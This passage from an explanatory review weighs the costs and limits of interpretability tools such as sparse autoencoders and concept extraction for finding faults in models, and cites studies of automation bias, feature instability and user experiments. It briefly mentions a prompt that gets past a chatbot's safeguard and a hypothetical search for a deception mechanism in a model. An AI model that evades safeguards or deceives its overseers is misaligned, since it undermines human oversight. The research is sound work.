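These premises make a good case for automating the search, since no expert can read everything and ranking features by the errors they accompany can cut thousands to a short list. Automating the judgement as well is justified only if the software's verdicts are about as reliable as an expert's. Kim, Lee and colleagues doubt that they are, because language models now both write the labels and grade them, and nobody has a correct set of labels to compare them with. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research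 on networks' internal workings, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) add that a labelling model can repeat the same mistake across every feature it describes, whereas human investigators are somewhat independent of one another.

Experts are also an imperfect standard, since *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* found that their published explanations can be subjective or incomplete. Finding out how far AI agents can replace experts therefore requires testing the agents on faults with known answers.

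The *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026) makes a narrower proposal, which would remove only the need to know how a model works inside. It describes a system that would let specialists in a subject question a model, get explanations in the terms of their own field and order corrections. A dermatologist could then debug a skin-cancer model without an engineer, though the dermatologist's judgement would still be necessary.

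### The case for assisting the expert

Concept extraction can assist experts by finding patterns, but a person still has to judge which patterns are faults. A toxicity classifier can have a concept that is active on comments about Muslims without being faulty, because it has to process such comments somehow. It is faulty if it treats harmless ones as toxic, but the activations do not show which comments are harmless. The training data may not show what counts as a fault either, as with the wolves in snow, so the judgement has to come from outside the model. Someone then has to test whether the model depends on the pattern.

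Barez and colleagues hold this view and divide the work accordingly. Software extracts the candidates, ranks and labels them, and runs routine checks. People define the scope, adjust the ranking, audit a sample of the labels, investigate odd cases and decide what to do. The survey suggests that experts review perhaps 5% of the labels, picked at random, without knowing which ones the software has already flagged. For an SAE with 16,384 features, that is about 820 labels, or 137 hours at ten minutes each, so experts still have a lot of work even with the software's help. To reduce this work, Kim, Lee and colleagues train a classifier on an expert's verdicts on a few features and apply it to the rest, assuming that features with similar profiles have similar defects.

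Language models know about wolves and deserts too, so a human doesn't seem necessary for judging questions of fact. But whether a cactus is a fair clue to a desert woodpecker also depends on where people will use the model, and whoever deploys it has to decide that. They could write the decision down once and have software apply it to each case. Barez and colleagues recommend something close to this, with people setting the criteria and automation applying them. Experts might then have little left to do, and the arguments for assisting them and for replacing them would differ less than they first appear to.

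Been Kim, who led the work on TCAV, gives a different reason for keeping people involved. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose conversations in which a language model keeps track of what the user knows and offers help unprompted, to improve the user's understanding of the model. For debugging, they imagine an assistant trained on a project's experiments, code changes and failures, which would suggest hypotheses and point out patterns the developers had overlooked. They value the developers' understanding apart from any repair it leads to, because it helps people keep up with increasingly capable models. On this view, a tool that repaired the model without teaching anyone about it would fall short, however much time it saved.

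Kim, Hewitt and colleagues concede that a conversation may miss important behaviour and is a poor choice for high-stakes work on models that might deceive. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) adds that the explanation depends on the path the conversation takes, which makes it hard to reproduce or compare with others, and that a language model's fluent account need not reflect the computation that produced the output. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues had partly anticipated the difficulty of reproducing and comparing explanations, and suggested ending each conversation with a written report that others can check. The report could still misdescribe that computation, so the expert would still have to test what the model said. Their debugging assistant is hypothetical, and they agree that one important measure of such a system is whether people debug faster with it.

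### The case for doing without concepts

In 2015, a Google image service labelled photographs of Black people as gorillas. In *EIS II* (2023), part of a series of posts on interpretability for engineers, Stephen Casper imagines two people trying to fix such a model. Alice, an expert on networks' internals, finds the neurons that process faces and bodies and publishes a detailed hypothesis with five kinds of evidence. The hypothesis is slightly wrong, and when another researcher edits the model based on it, the model starts classifying many gorillas as human. Bob, who knows nothing about neural networks, looks at the training data, notices that it contains very few Black people, and suggests adding more. Retraining mostly fixes the problem.

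Casper assumes that engineers want a model that works, and that any evidence that helps them get one is as good as any other. Looking at the data or running more tests often takes less work than studying activations and can be less prone to error. A concept tool is therefore worth using only where it beats these simpler methods. Casper accepts that some problems will need the more complicated approach. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) is more dismissive. It argues that years of research on networks' internal mechanisms have failed to provide insight into AI behaviour, and notes that Google DeepMind researchers made SAEs a lower priority in March 2025.

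Peng and colleagues reply that DeepMind's disappointing results concerned concepts people could already name. In the parable, Bob succeeds because the cause is visible in the data and he happens to look for it. Someone leafing through the wolf photographs might notice the snow, but nobody can leaf through the text that trained a language model. Testing behaviour has a similar limit, because somebody has to think of the right inputs, and it can reveal a failure without revealing the cause. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a developer can know which prompt gets past a chatbot's safeguard without knowing which part of the model was responsible or how to improve it.

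A fix that ignores the cause may leave it in place. A reader of Casper's post pointed out that Google's remedy, at least as of 2018, was to stop labelling anything as a gorilla.

There is still a strong case for comparing concept extraction with simpler methods. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that prompting often controls a model better than intervening on its activations does, and that current tools for reading a model's internals have given investigator agents no clear advantage.

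### A cost model with invented numbers

A simple calculation shows what the dispute turns on. The numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose an expert takes *r* minutes to read a candidate concept and *c* minutes to test it, and a share *p* of the candidates point to a true cause. The expert will on average go through 1/*p* candidates to find one that does, so a true cause costs

(*r* + *c*)/*p* minutes.

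Without the tool, the expert takes *h* minutes to think of a hypothesis and is right a share *q* of the time, so a true cause costs

(*h* + *c*)/*q* minutes.

Let *h* = 30, *c* = 60, *q* = 0.3 and *r* = 10. Unaided work then costs 90/0.3 = 300 minutes. With the tool, the cost is 70/0.5 = 140 minutes if half the candidates are right, but 70/0.1 = 700 if only a tenth are. The two methods cost the same when

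*p* = *q*(*r* + *c*)/(*h* + *c*) = 0.3 × 70/90 ≈ 0.23.

The tool can save time even if it is somewhat less accurate than the expert's own guesses, because reading a label is quicker than coming up with a guess. But it cannot be much less accurate, because testing takes most of the time. Even if the expert could read a label instantly, the tool would have to be right a fifth of the time to break even. If tests take longer, this threshold rises towards *q*, the expert's own success rate.

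Quicker tests help both methods. The last column below assumes that a tool like SemSlicer cuts testing to ten minutes, which lowers the break-even point to 0.15.

| Method | Minutes per true cause, 60-minute test | Minutes per true cause, 10-minute test |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided, 30% right | 300 | 133 |
| Tool, 50% right | 140 | 40 |
| Tool, 30% right | 233 | 67 |
| Tool, 10% right | 700 | 200 |

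A real expert would test only the candidates that seem plausible. Suppose a poor tool offers 100 candidates, of which ten are right, and the expert reads them all and correctly throws out 72 of the 90 wrong ones. Reading all 100 and testing the remaining 28 takes 100 × 10 + 28 × 60 = 2,680 minutes, or 268 per true cause, which is slightly better than unaided work only because the expert screened the candidates first. If vague labels lead the expert to throw out three of the right candidates as well, the time per true cause rises to 2,500/7 ≈ 357 minutes, which is again worse than unaided work.

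### Harms that the cost model leaves out

The model assumes that the expert tests every hypothesis before relying on it, that the tests give the right answer, and that the list includes a true cause. When these assumptions fail, poor concepts can do more harm than wasting the expert's time.

An expert may accept a plausible concept without testing it. Psychologists call this tendency automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. The report describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotated data with AI suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort, or if they had a favourable attitude to AI. An expert faces the same temptation when a concept takes ten minutes to read and an hour to test. According to *When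 Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, covering aviation, medicine and the military, found that people are especially likely to skip independent checks when they have a lot to attend to.

Explanations do not reliably protect against this. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) cites an experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2021) in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendations, whether right or wrong. The explanations made teams no more accurate than the AI's answer and confidence alone did. An extracted concept is a kind of explanation, and a language model can write a convincing label for a bad concept.

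The opposite mistake is to stop searching because the tool shows nothing. Researchers on automation call this an error of omission, and they call following bad advice an error of commission. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that reports finding no mechanism for deception after analysing 30% of a model's computations, even though the mechanism could be in the other 70%. Someone who debugs without a tool knows that the search has been patchy, but someone looking at a list of thousands of labelled features can easily mistake it for a complete one.

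Experts may also fix on the first suggestion and interpret everything else in its light. This is anchoring, and one way to measure it is the weight that a person gives to advice:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate)/(advice − first estimate).

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 28 trained pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's help. An expert who first estimated 40%, saw an AI estimate of 60% and settled on 50% would have given the advice a weight of 0.5. A related statistical analysis found that the AI's estimate influenced the experts' final answers almost as much as their own first estimate did. Wrong advice overturned a correct first answer at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure made the resulting errors larger but not more frequent. More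 experienced participants relied less on the AI.

Accuracy nevertheless improved overall, so the experiment does not show that the pathologists would have been better off without help. They were also estimating a number on a scale, which is simpler than forming a hypothesis about a network. But they made their own estimates before seeing the AI's, whereas an expert who starts debugging by reading a list of concepts has no earlier judgment to compare it with.

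The last harm is repairing the wrong thing, as happened in Casper's parable. A bad test can cause this even when the expert is careful. Kim, Lee and colleagues describe pairs of features that divide one concept arbitrarily, such as two that each respond to some mathematical terms with no discernible difference between them. If snow were split like this, suppressing one of the two features might barely change the wolf classifier's answers. The expert would then drop the right hypothesis and move to a worse one. Retraining can also make a wrong hypothesis look right. Adding photographs to remove a suspected cue may improve the model for an unrelated reason, and the improvement will look like confirmation.

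Research on automation bias suggests two precautions. The first is to make concepts easy to test before extracting more of them. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites findings that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. The second is for experts to write down a hypothesis before looking at the concepts, because over-reliance also falls when people have to decide for themselves before they see the AI's recommendation. With the invented numbers above, writing the hypothesis first adds 30 minutes to the 140 that a good tool takes, which is still far less than 300.

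## Tests of the concepts themselves

Whether a concept tool saves time depends largely on what share of its candidates point to a true cause. Researchers can estimate this share without recruiting users, by planting a defect in a model and checking whether the tool lists it. They can also test whether the extracted concepts reflect the model at all and whether their labels are accurate.

### Recovering known faults

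Suppose a classifier has learned to associate dogs with snow, and it fails to recognise a dog on grass. Adding the snow concept to the image's activation should correct the prediction. *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations* (Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2022) builds on this idea with a method called CCE, which searches for the concepts that would need to be increased or decreased to correct a photograph's misclassification.

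CCE starts with 170 supplied concepts, each defined by 100 pictures that show it and 100 that do not. It drops two concepts that the network's activations do not distinguish well enough. For a photograph *x* with the correct answer *y*, it then looks for weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on that minimise

error(*y*, *g*(*a*(*x*) + Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*h*ᵢ)) + α Σᵢ |*w*ᵢ| + β‖*w*‖.

Here *h*ᵢ is the direction of concept *i*, scaled so that a weight of 1 adds the largest amount of the concept found in its example pictures. The first term shrinks as the prediction improves, and the other two keep the changes few and small. CCE also does not allow adding snow to a photograph that already has it, or removing it from one without it.

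Abid and colleagues trained 20 classifiers to tell five kinds of animal apart. In each training set, one animal always appeared with the same object or setting, such as dogs with snow. They ran CCE on 50 misclassified photographs of that animal without that object or setting. On average, CCE ranked the missing object or setting among its top three concepts for 95% of the photographs. Picking concepts at random would have included it 2% of the time. When CCE was run on a control model without the planted association, it included it 4% of the time, so the method was responding to the association and not just to the pictures.

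The 95% figure that Abid and colleagues call precision is a hit rate, since at least two of the three concepts on each list are not the planted cue. The share of candidates that point to the cause is therefore 0.95/3 ≈ 0.32. This is still above 0.23, the break-even point in the cost model, which uses invented numbers.

However, the planted cues were all on the list of supplied concepts. When the right concept was missing, CCE returned others that resembled it or tended to occur with it. This is a useful hint, but it could also lead to the wrong repair. An expert who saw "ski" instead of "snow" might add photographs of dogs without skis but still in snow. The same limit applies to a test on a real skin-disease classifier. For 23 of 24 misclassified photographs of allergic contact dermatitis on dark skin, CCE listed dark skin among the three concepts that counted most against the right answer.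 The training data had 259 images of the condition on the lightest skin and only 24 on dark skin. CCE could identify the problem because the researchers had added "dark skin type" to the list beforehand.

Having to collect 200 pictures for each concept limits how many concepts a person can supply. Piratla, Heo and colleagues (2023) used words instead of pictures in *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware*. Their method, U-ACE, uses CLIP, a network trained on images and text together, to score how well each word fits each picture. It then looks for the combination of word scores that best predicts the classifier's output.

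Long lists of words create a new problem, because some irrelevant words will fit the output by accident. Piratla and colleagues prove, for a simplified case, that the chance of an ordinary linear fit ranking the only relevant concept first falls exponentially with the number of concepts. In their tests, one earlier method listed "towel rack" among the ten most important concepts for a coast. U-ACE tries to avoid such errors by estimating an uncertainty for each score:

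score = cos θ · cos α,

uncertainty = sin θ · sin α.

The angle θ is small when CLIP scores the word as a good match for the picture. The angle α is small when the classifier's activations can reproduce CLIP's scores for that word. If the activations contain no information about towel racks, α is close to 90 degrees, so the score is close to zero and the uncertainty is high.

The main test used a standard image classifier and 2,020 words from human annotators' notes. For 40 classes, the annotators had already identified an incidental cue, such as a door for the class "doormat". Unlike planted defects, these faults arose naturally. U-ACE placed the known cue among its top 50 words for 36 of the 40 classes, whereas a random list of 50 words would be expected to include it for about one. But the longer lists are much less efficient to read:

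| Words read per class | Classes with the known cue on the list | Further words read for each further cue found |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25 | 16 |
| 25 | 33 | 75 |
| 50 | 36 | 333 |

Piratla and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only how often U-ACE found the known cue. Their evidence about the rest of each list is anecdotal, so the share of words that would lead an expert to investigate a false cause is unknown.

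Neither test covers the hardest part of automated extraction, because a person had already put the right concept on the list. Spurious correlation removal, one of the tests in SAEBench, comes closer because it uses features that an algorithm found, in this case a sparse autoencoder (SAE). A researcher trains a small classifier on a language model's activations using biased data, for example with only male doctors. The researcher then sets the SAE features most associated with gender to zero and measures how much of the bias disappears. Because the researcher specifies the fault in advance, the test measures whether the features can help repair it, not whether an expert would have discovered it by reading them.

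The test is unreliable even as a measure of repair, according to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026). Chanin built artificial activations from 16,384 known directions and could therefore construct a perfect SAE for comparison. When the test removed ten features, 11 of 35 trained SAEs scored higher than the perfect one. When it removed 500, better SAEs tended to score worse, with a rank correlation of −0.64. A team that used this score to choose an SAE for debugging could easily choose a bad one.

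### Whether the concepts belong to the model

An SAE can copy activations well without finding the concepts that make them up. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, demonstrated this with artificial activations of 100 numbers each. Every activation was a mixture of about 20 directions out of 3,200, and the researchers knew all 3,200. They trained four types of SAE with the right number of features and the right number active at a time. They measured the quality of the copies by explained variance,

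1 − (average of ‖*a* − *â*‖²)/(average of ‖*a* − *ā*‖²),

where *â* is the copy and *ā* the average activation. A score of 1 means a perfect copy, and 0 means the SAE does no better than always returning the average.

When all the directions were equally common, three of the four types scored about 0.67 but recovered almost none of the true directions, and one found three of 3,200. The fourth type, TopK, found 99.9%. In a more realistic version, where some directions were much rarer than others, all four types scored about 0.71. TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others recovered 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

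The cause of a fault may be one of the rare directions, so an expert who trusted the good copying score could search the whole list, find nothing and wrongly conclude that the model was sound. Each direction in these artificial activations occurred independently of the others, unlike in real networks. Korznikov and colleagues expect more realistic data to make recovery harder.

Nobody knows the true directions in a real language model, so their second experiment compared ordinary SAEs with three deliberately handicapped versions. In the first, the decoder kept its random starting directions throughout training. In the second, the encoder kept its random starting weights. In the third, the decoder could change, but each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start. Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles.

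The third version did nearly as well as the ordinary SAEs. Its labels predicted feature activity with an accuracy of 0.87, against 0.90 for the ordinary SAEs. Its best single feature for a given concept, such as a profession or a programming language, identified examples of that concept with an accuracy of 0.69, against 0.72. The researchers also tested whether changing feature values could alter one fact without changing others, for example by making the model place Paris in Japan but still output that Parisians speak French. On this test, the third version scored 0.73 and the ordinary SAEs scored 0.72.

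These results show that high scores do not prove an SAE has found the model's own concepts, but not that random directions are as good as learned ones. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by about 37 degrees, which leaves room to pick up a real concept, and the encoder in this version could learn freely. Results were worse when the random directions were completely fixed. With a fixed decoder, SAEs scored 0.57 to 0.62 on the fact-changing test, against 0.72 to 0.74 for ordinary SAEs. With a fixed encoder, only about 30% of features had a label accuracy above 0.7. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on the method.

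A readable concept can mislead an expert if it plays no real part in the model's decision. Some features of the handicapped SAEs had sensible labels, such as "time-related expressions indicating future events and deadlines".

### Two runs, two lists

If SAEs found a model's true concepts, repeating the training should produce the same features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They paired the features of two SAEs to maximize overall similarity. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

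In SAEs with about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, only 30% of features were shared between runs. In smaller SAEs for the much smaller Pythia 160M, 42% of features were shared. Even after nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a typical SAE's features had appeared in no other run. Some of these features had good labels. For example, the label for a feature that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases scored 0.865, but the feature matched to it in the second SAE was unrelated.

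An expert who finds no snow concept cannot conclude that the model ignores snow, since another run might have produced one. Reading the lists from several runs would help but adds work.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, report a more reassuring result. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and estimated for each feature the probability of finding a similar one in another run. The average was about 0.75, and most features turned up either in nearly every run or in almost none. This average is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's figure, but GPT-2 is a small model and the SAEs had only 16,384 features. Paulo and Belrose had found more agreement with smaller models and SAEs.

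The unstable features contributed little to the copy. Removing some of the stable features damaged it much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The researchers chose that ratio because the unstable features were active less often. The unstable features of different runs also lay in much the same region of activation space. The runs seem to have divided that region into features differently, so an unstable feature from one run has no exact counterpart in another.

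This is less reassuring for someone looking for a fault, because unstable features tend to respond to rare, superficial patterns, such as punctuation or fragments of words, and a classifier may well have learned to rely on one of these. The word "substring" appeared in the labels of 38.9% of unstable features and 11.3% of stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues show that collecting features from many runs and keeping the ones that recur most produces a more stable SAE. Its reconstructions are nearly as accurate as usual, but the selection could discard a rare feature that an expert needs.

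The features an SAE learns also depend on the amount of training data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with reference versions trained on 500 million. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, the share of features that closely matched the reference rose from 2% to 17% and then 29%. Many benchmark scores were already near the reference at 5 million tokens. In one loosely matched pair, the feature from the SAE trained on less data had a label about cancer and medical research, while the reference feature had one about mathematical expressions and code.

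A hospital that trained an SAE on a modest number of records could therefore get respectable scores even if its list of concepts was unreliable. Ghosh and colleagues recommend checking whether features reappear before drawing conclusions from individual ones.

### Whether the benchmarks can pick a better tool

Experts usually use SAEs that someone else trained, and may choose them by their benchmark scores. Besides spurious correlation removal, Chanin examined five other measures of SAE quality. One check was to run each test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. For label accuracy, two single runs had to differ by at least 0.016 for the difference to be meaningful. For the accuracy of the best single feature in SAEBench's original concept test, the minimum was 0.035. Korznikov and colleagues found a gap of 0.03 between ordinary and handicapped SAEs on that kind of test,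 which is too small to establish from a single run of each.

Chanin then trained four variants of one type of SAE three times each. The variants differed by clearly more than random variation on only seven of 34 scores, and four of those seven measured only how accurately the SAE copied its input. On several other scores, a different variant did best in each of the three repetitions.

A newer version of the concept test, sae-probes, did best. It uses 113 datasets, while the original uses five. Its reliability makes it useful for comparing tools, but it starts from concepts that people chose in advance. Scores for label accuracy come closest to an expert's task, but they are hard to validate. Chanin could not check them against known answers because artificial activations have no text for a label to describe.

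### Labels that miss most of a concept

A label can also be wrong when the feature is real. In Paulo and Belrose's detection tests, about 32,000 features scored 0.72 on average, and a quarter scored below 0.62. An expert reading these labels would be misled fairly often about what a feature responds to.

A high score can hide another problem. Few of the random passages in a detection test will fit the label, so the test hardly measures how often the feature fails to respond when it should. Feature sensitivity measures this directly:

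sensitivity = (new passages that fit the label and activate the feature)/(new passages that fit the label).

Suppose a feature labeled "comments about Muslims" is active on 50 test comments, all about Muslims, and inactive on 50 random ones, none about Muslims. The label gets a perfect score. But if someone writes 100 new comments about Muslims and the feature is active on only 40, its sensitivity is 0.4.

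Suppose an expert uses this feature to check a toxicity classifier on 1,000 harmless comments, 100 of them about Muslims. The classifier wrongly marks 20% of the comments about Muslims as toxic and 2% of the rest. The feature picks out 40 of the comments about Muslims, which include eight errors, a rate of 20%. The other 960 comments contain 30 errors, about 3%. The expert would see the bias but find only eight of the 20 misclassified comments about Muslims. If the errors were concentrated in the 60 that the feature missed, the comparison might show no bias. An expert who used the same feature to check the repair would overlook those 60 comments again.

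One cause of low sensitivity is feature absorption, in which a specific feature activates in place of a general one on some inputs. Paulo and Belrose describe a feature for words starting with L that may stay inactive on "lion" because the SAE has a separate feature for that word. Ghosh and colleagues found that training on more data did not consistently reduce absorption.

The concept tests give some idea of how large the problem is. Each test starts with a concept and uses the feature that identifies it best, so the results include missed cases as well as false alarms. On one widely used SAE for Gemma-2-2B, Chanin found that the best single feature classified 76% of examples correctly, and five features together classified 80%. An expert who relied on one feature would therefore put about a quarter of the examples in the wrong group. Peng and colleagues suggest having a language model label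 the data directly, which avoids this problem once someone has named the concept.

More readable features are not necessarily more useful either. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on randomly chosen activations with SAEs trained on activations chosen to be as different from one another as possible. The SAEs trained on varied activations had better label scores in 79% of comparisons, but those trained on randomly chosen ones reconstructed activations more accurately and were better at changing one fact without disturbing others. A team that chose the SAE with the clearest labels could therefore get a less faithful picture of the model.

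### Changing the pictures changes the explanation

Measuring how important a concept is to a model requires running the model on a set of inputs, called the probe dataset. Ramaswamy and colleagues showed in 2022 that changing the probe dataset can drastically change the explanation. Piratla and colleagues repeated the comparison with a model that classifies scenes, such as pastures and runways. They ranked 730 concepts by importance for 50 kinds of scene twice, using a different collection of photographs each time.

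The model was the same both times, but with TCAV the important concepts moved by an average of 41% of the length of the list, or about 300 places. U-ACE reduced this to 19%, or about 140 places. Concepts also moved by 41% with a method that used human annotations of the concepts in each picture, so better recognition of concepts would not solve the problem. Part of the cause is that some concepts are rare or absent in one of the collections, and no method can measure the importance of a concept, such as the sea, from pictures that do not contain it.

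In debugging, this can make an expert rule out the true cause. If a hospital examines a skin-cancer model using photographs without rulers, the concept list will not reveal the model's reliance on rulers. The list will show no problem for the same reason that the model's test accuracy looks good. Experts should therefore choose probe images that resemble the ones the model will be used on.

Piratla and colleagues summarise two other objections from Ramaswamy and colleagues. The first is that some concepts are harder for a network to learn than the class they are meant to explain, so it is doubtful that the network uses them to recognise the class. An expert who tried to remove such a cue might be working on something the model never used. The second is that explanations typically contain far more concepts than a person can easily take in. CCE's penalty on the number of concepts is one response,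 but a shorter list can also leave out the true cause. Eleven known cues were missing from U-ACE's top ten but appeared further down in its top 50.

### Whether extraction is needed at all

Many of these difficulties arise because an SAE is a second network, with its own settings, training data and random start. Researchers adopted SAEs largely because individual neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. In late 2026, several groups challenged that assumption.

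In the October essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that people can understand most neurons directly. Part of the evidence comes from InceptionV1, an image network that had helped convince researchers that neurons were unreadable. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with later improvements in network design, and 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

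Cammarata treats the positive and negative activations of each neuron in the language model Qwen3-32B as two separate units, and estimates that about 90% of these units have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata acknowledges that the figures depend on how weak activations are treated and what counts as a single job. For instance, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

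*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports follow-up experiments on another Qwen model. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero increased the model's prediction error by only 2.9%, which suggests that only a small share of neurons matters much at any moment. AI agents also wrote descriptions of neurons, and a second model using these descriptions was 95% accurate at telling passages that activated a neuron from random text. Random text seldom fits a description, so this result has the same weakness as the usual SAE label test. A model also wrote new text from the descriptions, and some of this text activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This shows that a description can identify what a neuron responds to, but it doesn't show how often the neuron responds to text that fits the description.

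*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) reported that neurons can describe a model's computations as sparsely as SAE features do. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026), from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, came to a similar view. Shone and Dunlap looked at both what activates neurons and what neurons add to the output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

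One of their neurons promotes the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs have little in common, so an expert who looked only at them might call the neuron unreadable, even though its effect on the output is simple. The existing automatic description covered only when the neuron was active and did not mention John.

The critics mostly question how far these results extend. Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in a single model, so *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons to keep the prediction error within the same limit. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew. But the number of neurons needed for each token, which matters more to someone tracing a fault, grew about twentyfold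 because larger models have so many more neurons.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, recalls that the field set out to explain and anticipate unexpected behaviour, including in situations unlike the training data. On that view, a neuron that is easy to read on ordinary text might be harder to read on the inputs that matter most for debugging.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, suggests that both sides may be partly right. A language model's layers pass information through a shared running total called the residual stream. Linsefors expects the model to pack many concepts into overlapping directions there, but not in the neurons that read from it and write to it. If so, experts could interpret neurons directly but would still need some form of extraction for the residual stream, where researchers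 train many SAEs.

Neurons have a practical advantage for debugging. A trained model has only one set of them, so two experts will not get different lists because of a random seed. The experts still need good descriptions of the neurons and a way to decide which to read first. A fault may also involve many neurons, since Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many of them.

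*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. SAEs show much the same pattern.

The recovery tests don't cover the expert's work, whichever units the expert reads. Abid and colleagues counted a success whenever the planted cue appeared in the top three concepts. Nobody had to choose "snow" over the other two, decide that relying on it was a mistake, or find a repair. An expert might dismiss a wrong concept in seconds, or spend a day on it because it sounds plausible. How much time a poor list wastes depends on which of these happens, and both Abid and colleagues and Piratla and colleagues left user studies for later.

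## Experiments in which people look for a known bias

A list of concepts that includes the true cause of a fault helps only if the reader identifies that cause. Researchers can test this by training a model to have a known bias, showing people an explanation of the model, and checking what they conclude. Most participants in these experiments were not machine-learning specialists, and several experiments used supplied concepts instead of automatically extracted ones.

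### Two invented animals

*Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) is the most direct test of extracted concepts. It examines whether explanations help people find biases better than looking only at a model's inputs and outputs. Photographs are poorly suited to this because participants bring their own knowledge of dogs or birds, and nobody knows for certain which cues the model uses. The researchers therefore wrote a program that draws two invented animals, Peeky and Stretchy.

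Each animal consists of eight blocks, four for the spine and four for the legs. One pair of legs sits further in on a Peeky and further out on a Stretchy. On a scale from 0 to 1, Peekies have leg positions up to 0.52 and Stretchies from 0.48 upwards. Between 0.48 and 0.52, an animal is equally likely to be either, so its leg position doesn't help to identify it.

The researchers planted two biases. In the ambiguous range, Stretchies tended to be red and Peekies blue, so a model could gain accuracy by using colour. Elsewhere the colours were spread more evenly, which made this bias hard to see. The second bias was in the shape of the blocks. Clear Peekies were mostly made of cubes and clear Stretchies of rounder blocks, but shape didn't help in the ambiguous cases. The background colour and the animal's posture were unrelated to the type of animal.

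A network trained on these pictures reached 96.7% accuracy. To find out what it relied on, Sixt and colleagues changed one attribute of a picture at a time. Changing the leg position flipped 42% of the network's answers, changing the colour 7%, the shape 4% and the background 3%. The last three figures are close together, but changing the colour moved the output in a consistent direction and changing the background did not. A straight-line fit explained 75% of the variation in how the output moved for colour, 31% for shape and less than 1% for the background. The correct answer was therefore that legs, colour and shape were relevant, and background and posture were not.

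Each participant saw one of three displays, all with 50 images. The simplest was a grid that sorted the images into five columns by the model's output, from "very certain Peeky" through "unsure" to "very certain Stretchy".

The second display used counterfactuals, pictures altered to change the model's answer. This was possible because the network was invertible, meaning that it could also run backwards from its features to a picture. If *z* is the list of features for a picture and *w* the classifier's weights, the output is *w* · *z* plus a constant. Adding α*w* to the features therefore changes the output by

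α(*w* · *w*),

and running the network backwards from the new features shows what such an animal would look like. Each row showed an animal changing gradually from one type towards the other.

The third display showed concepts extracted by matrix factorisation. Each row had five example pictures, with the region that corresponded to the concept highlighted.

Sixt and colleagues recruited 240 people online, all with academic degrees. They watched three tutorial videos, had to pass comprehension tests, and earned a bonus for every correct answer. The participants then judged whether each of the five attributes was relevant to the model and explained why. The researchers excluded 48 people whose written answers showed copying or a serious misunderstanding, leaving 192. The percentages below are shares of correct answers, and guessing would give 50%.

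| Attribute | Does the model rely on it? | Sorted grid (71 people) | Counterfactuals (62) | Extracted concepts (59) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | Yes, strongly | 85.9% | 100% | 45.8% |
| Animal's colour | Yes | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Shape of blocks | Yes, weakly | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background | No | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture | No | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| All five | | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

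The paper's text gives an overall score of 31.7% for concepts. The overall difference between counterfactuals and the grid was small enough that it could be due to chance. Counterfactuals helped people find the colour bias, but they also made more people suspect the background. The altered pictures changed the background by only 0.045 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.44 for the animal's colour, but twelve people noticed the background change and took it as a sign that the background mattered.

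### How people did worse than guessing

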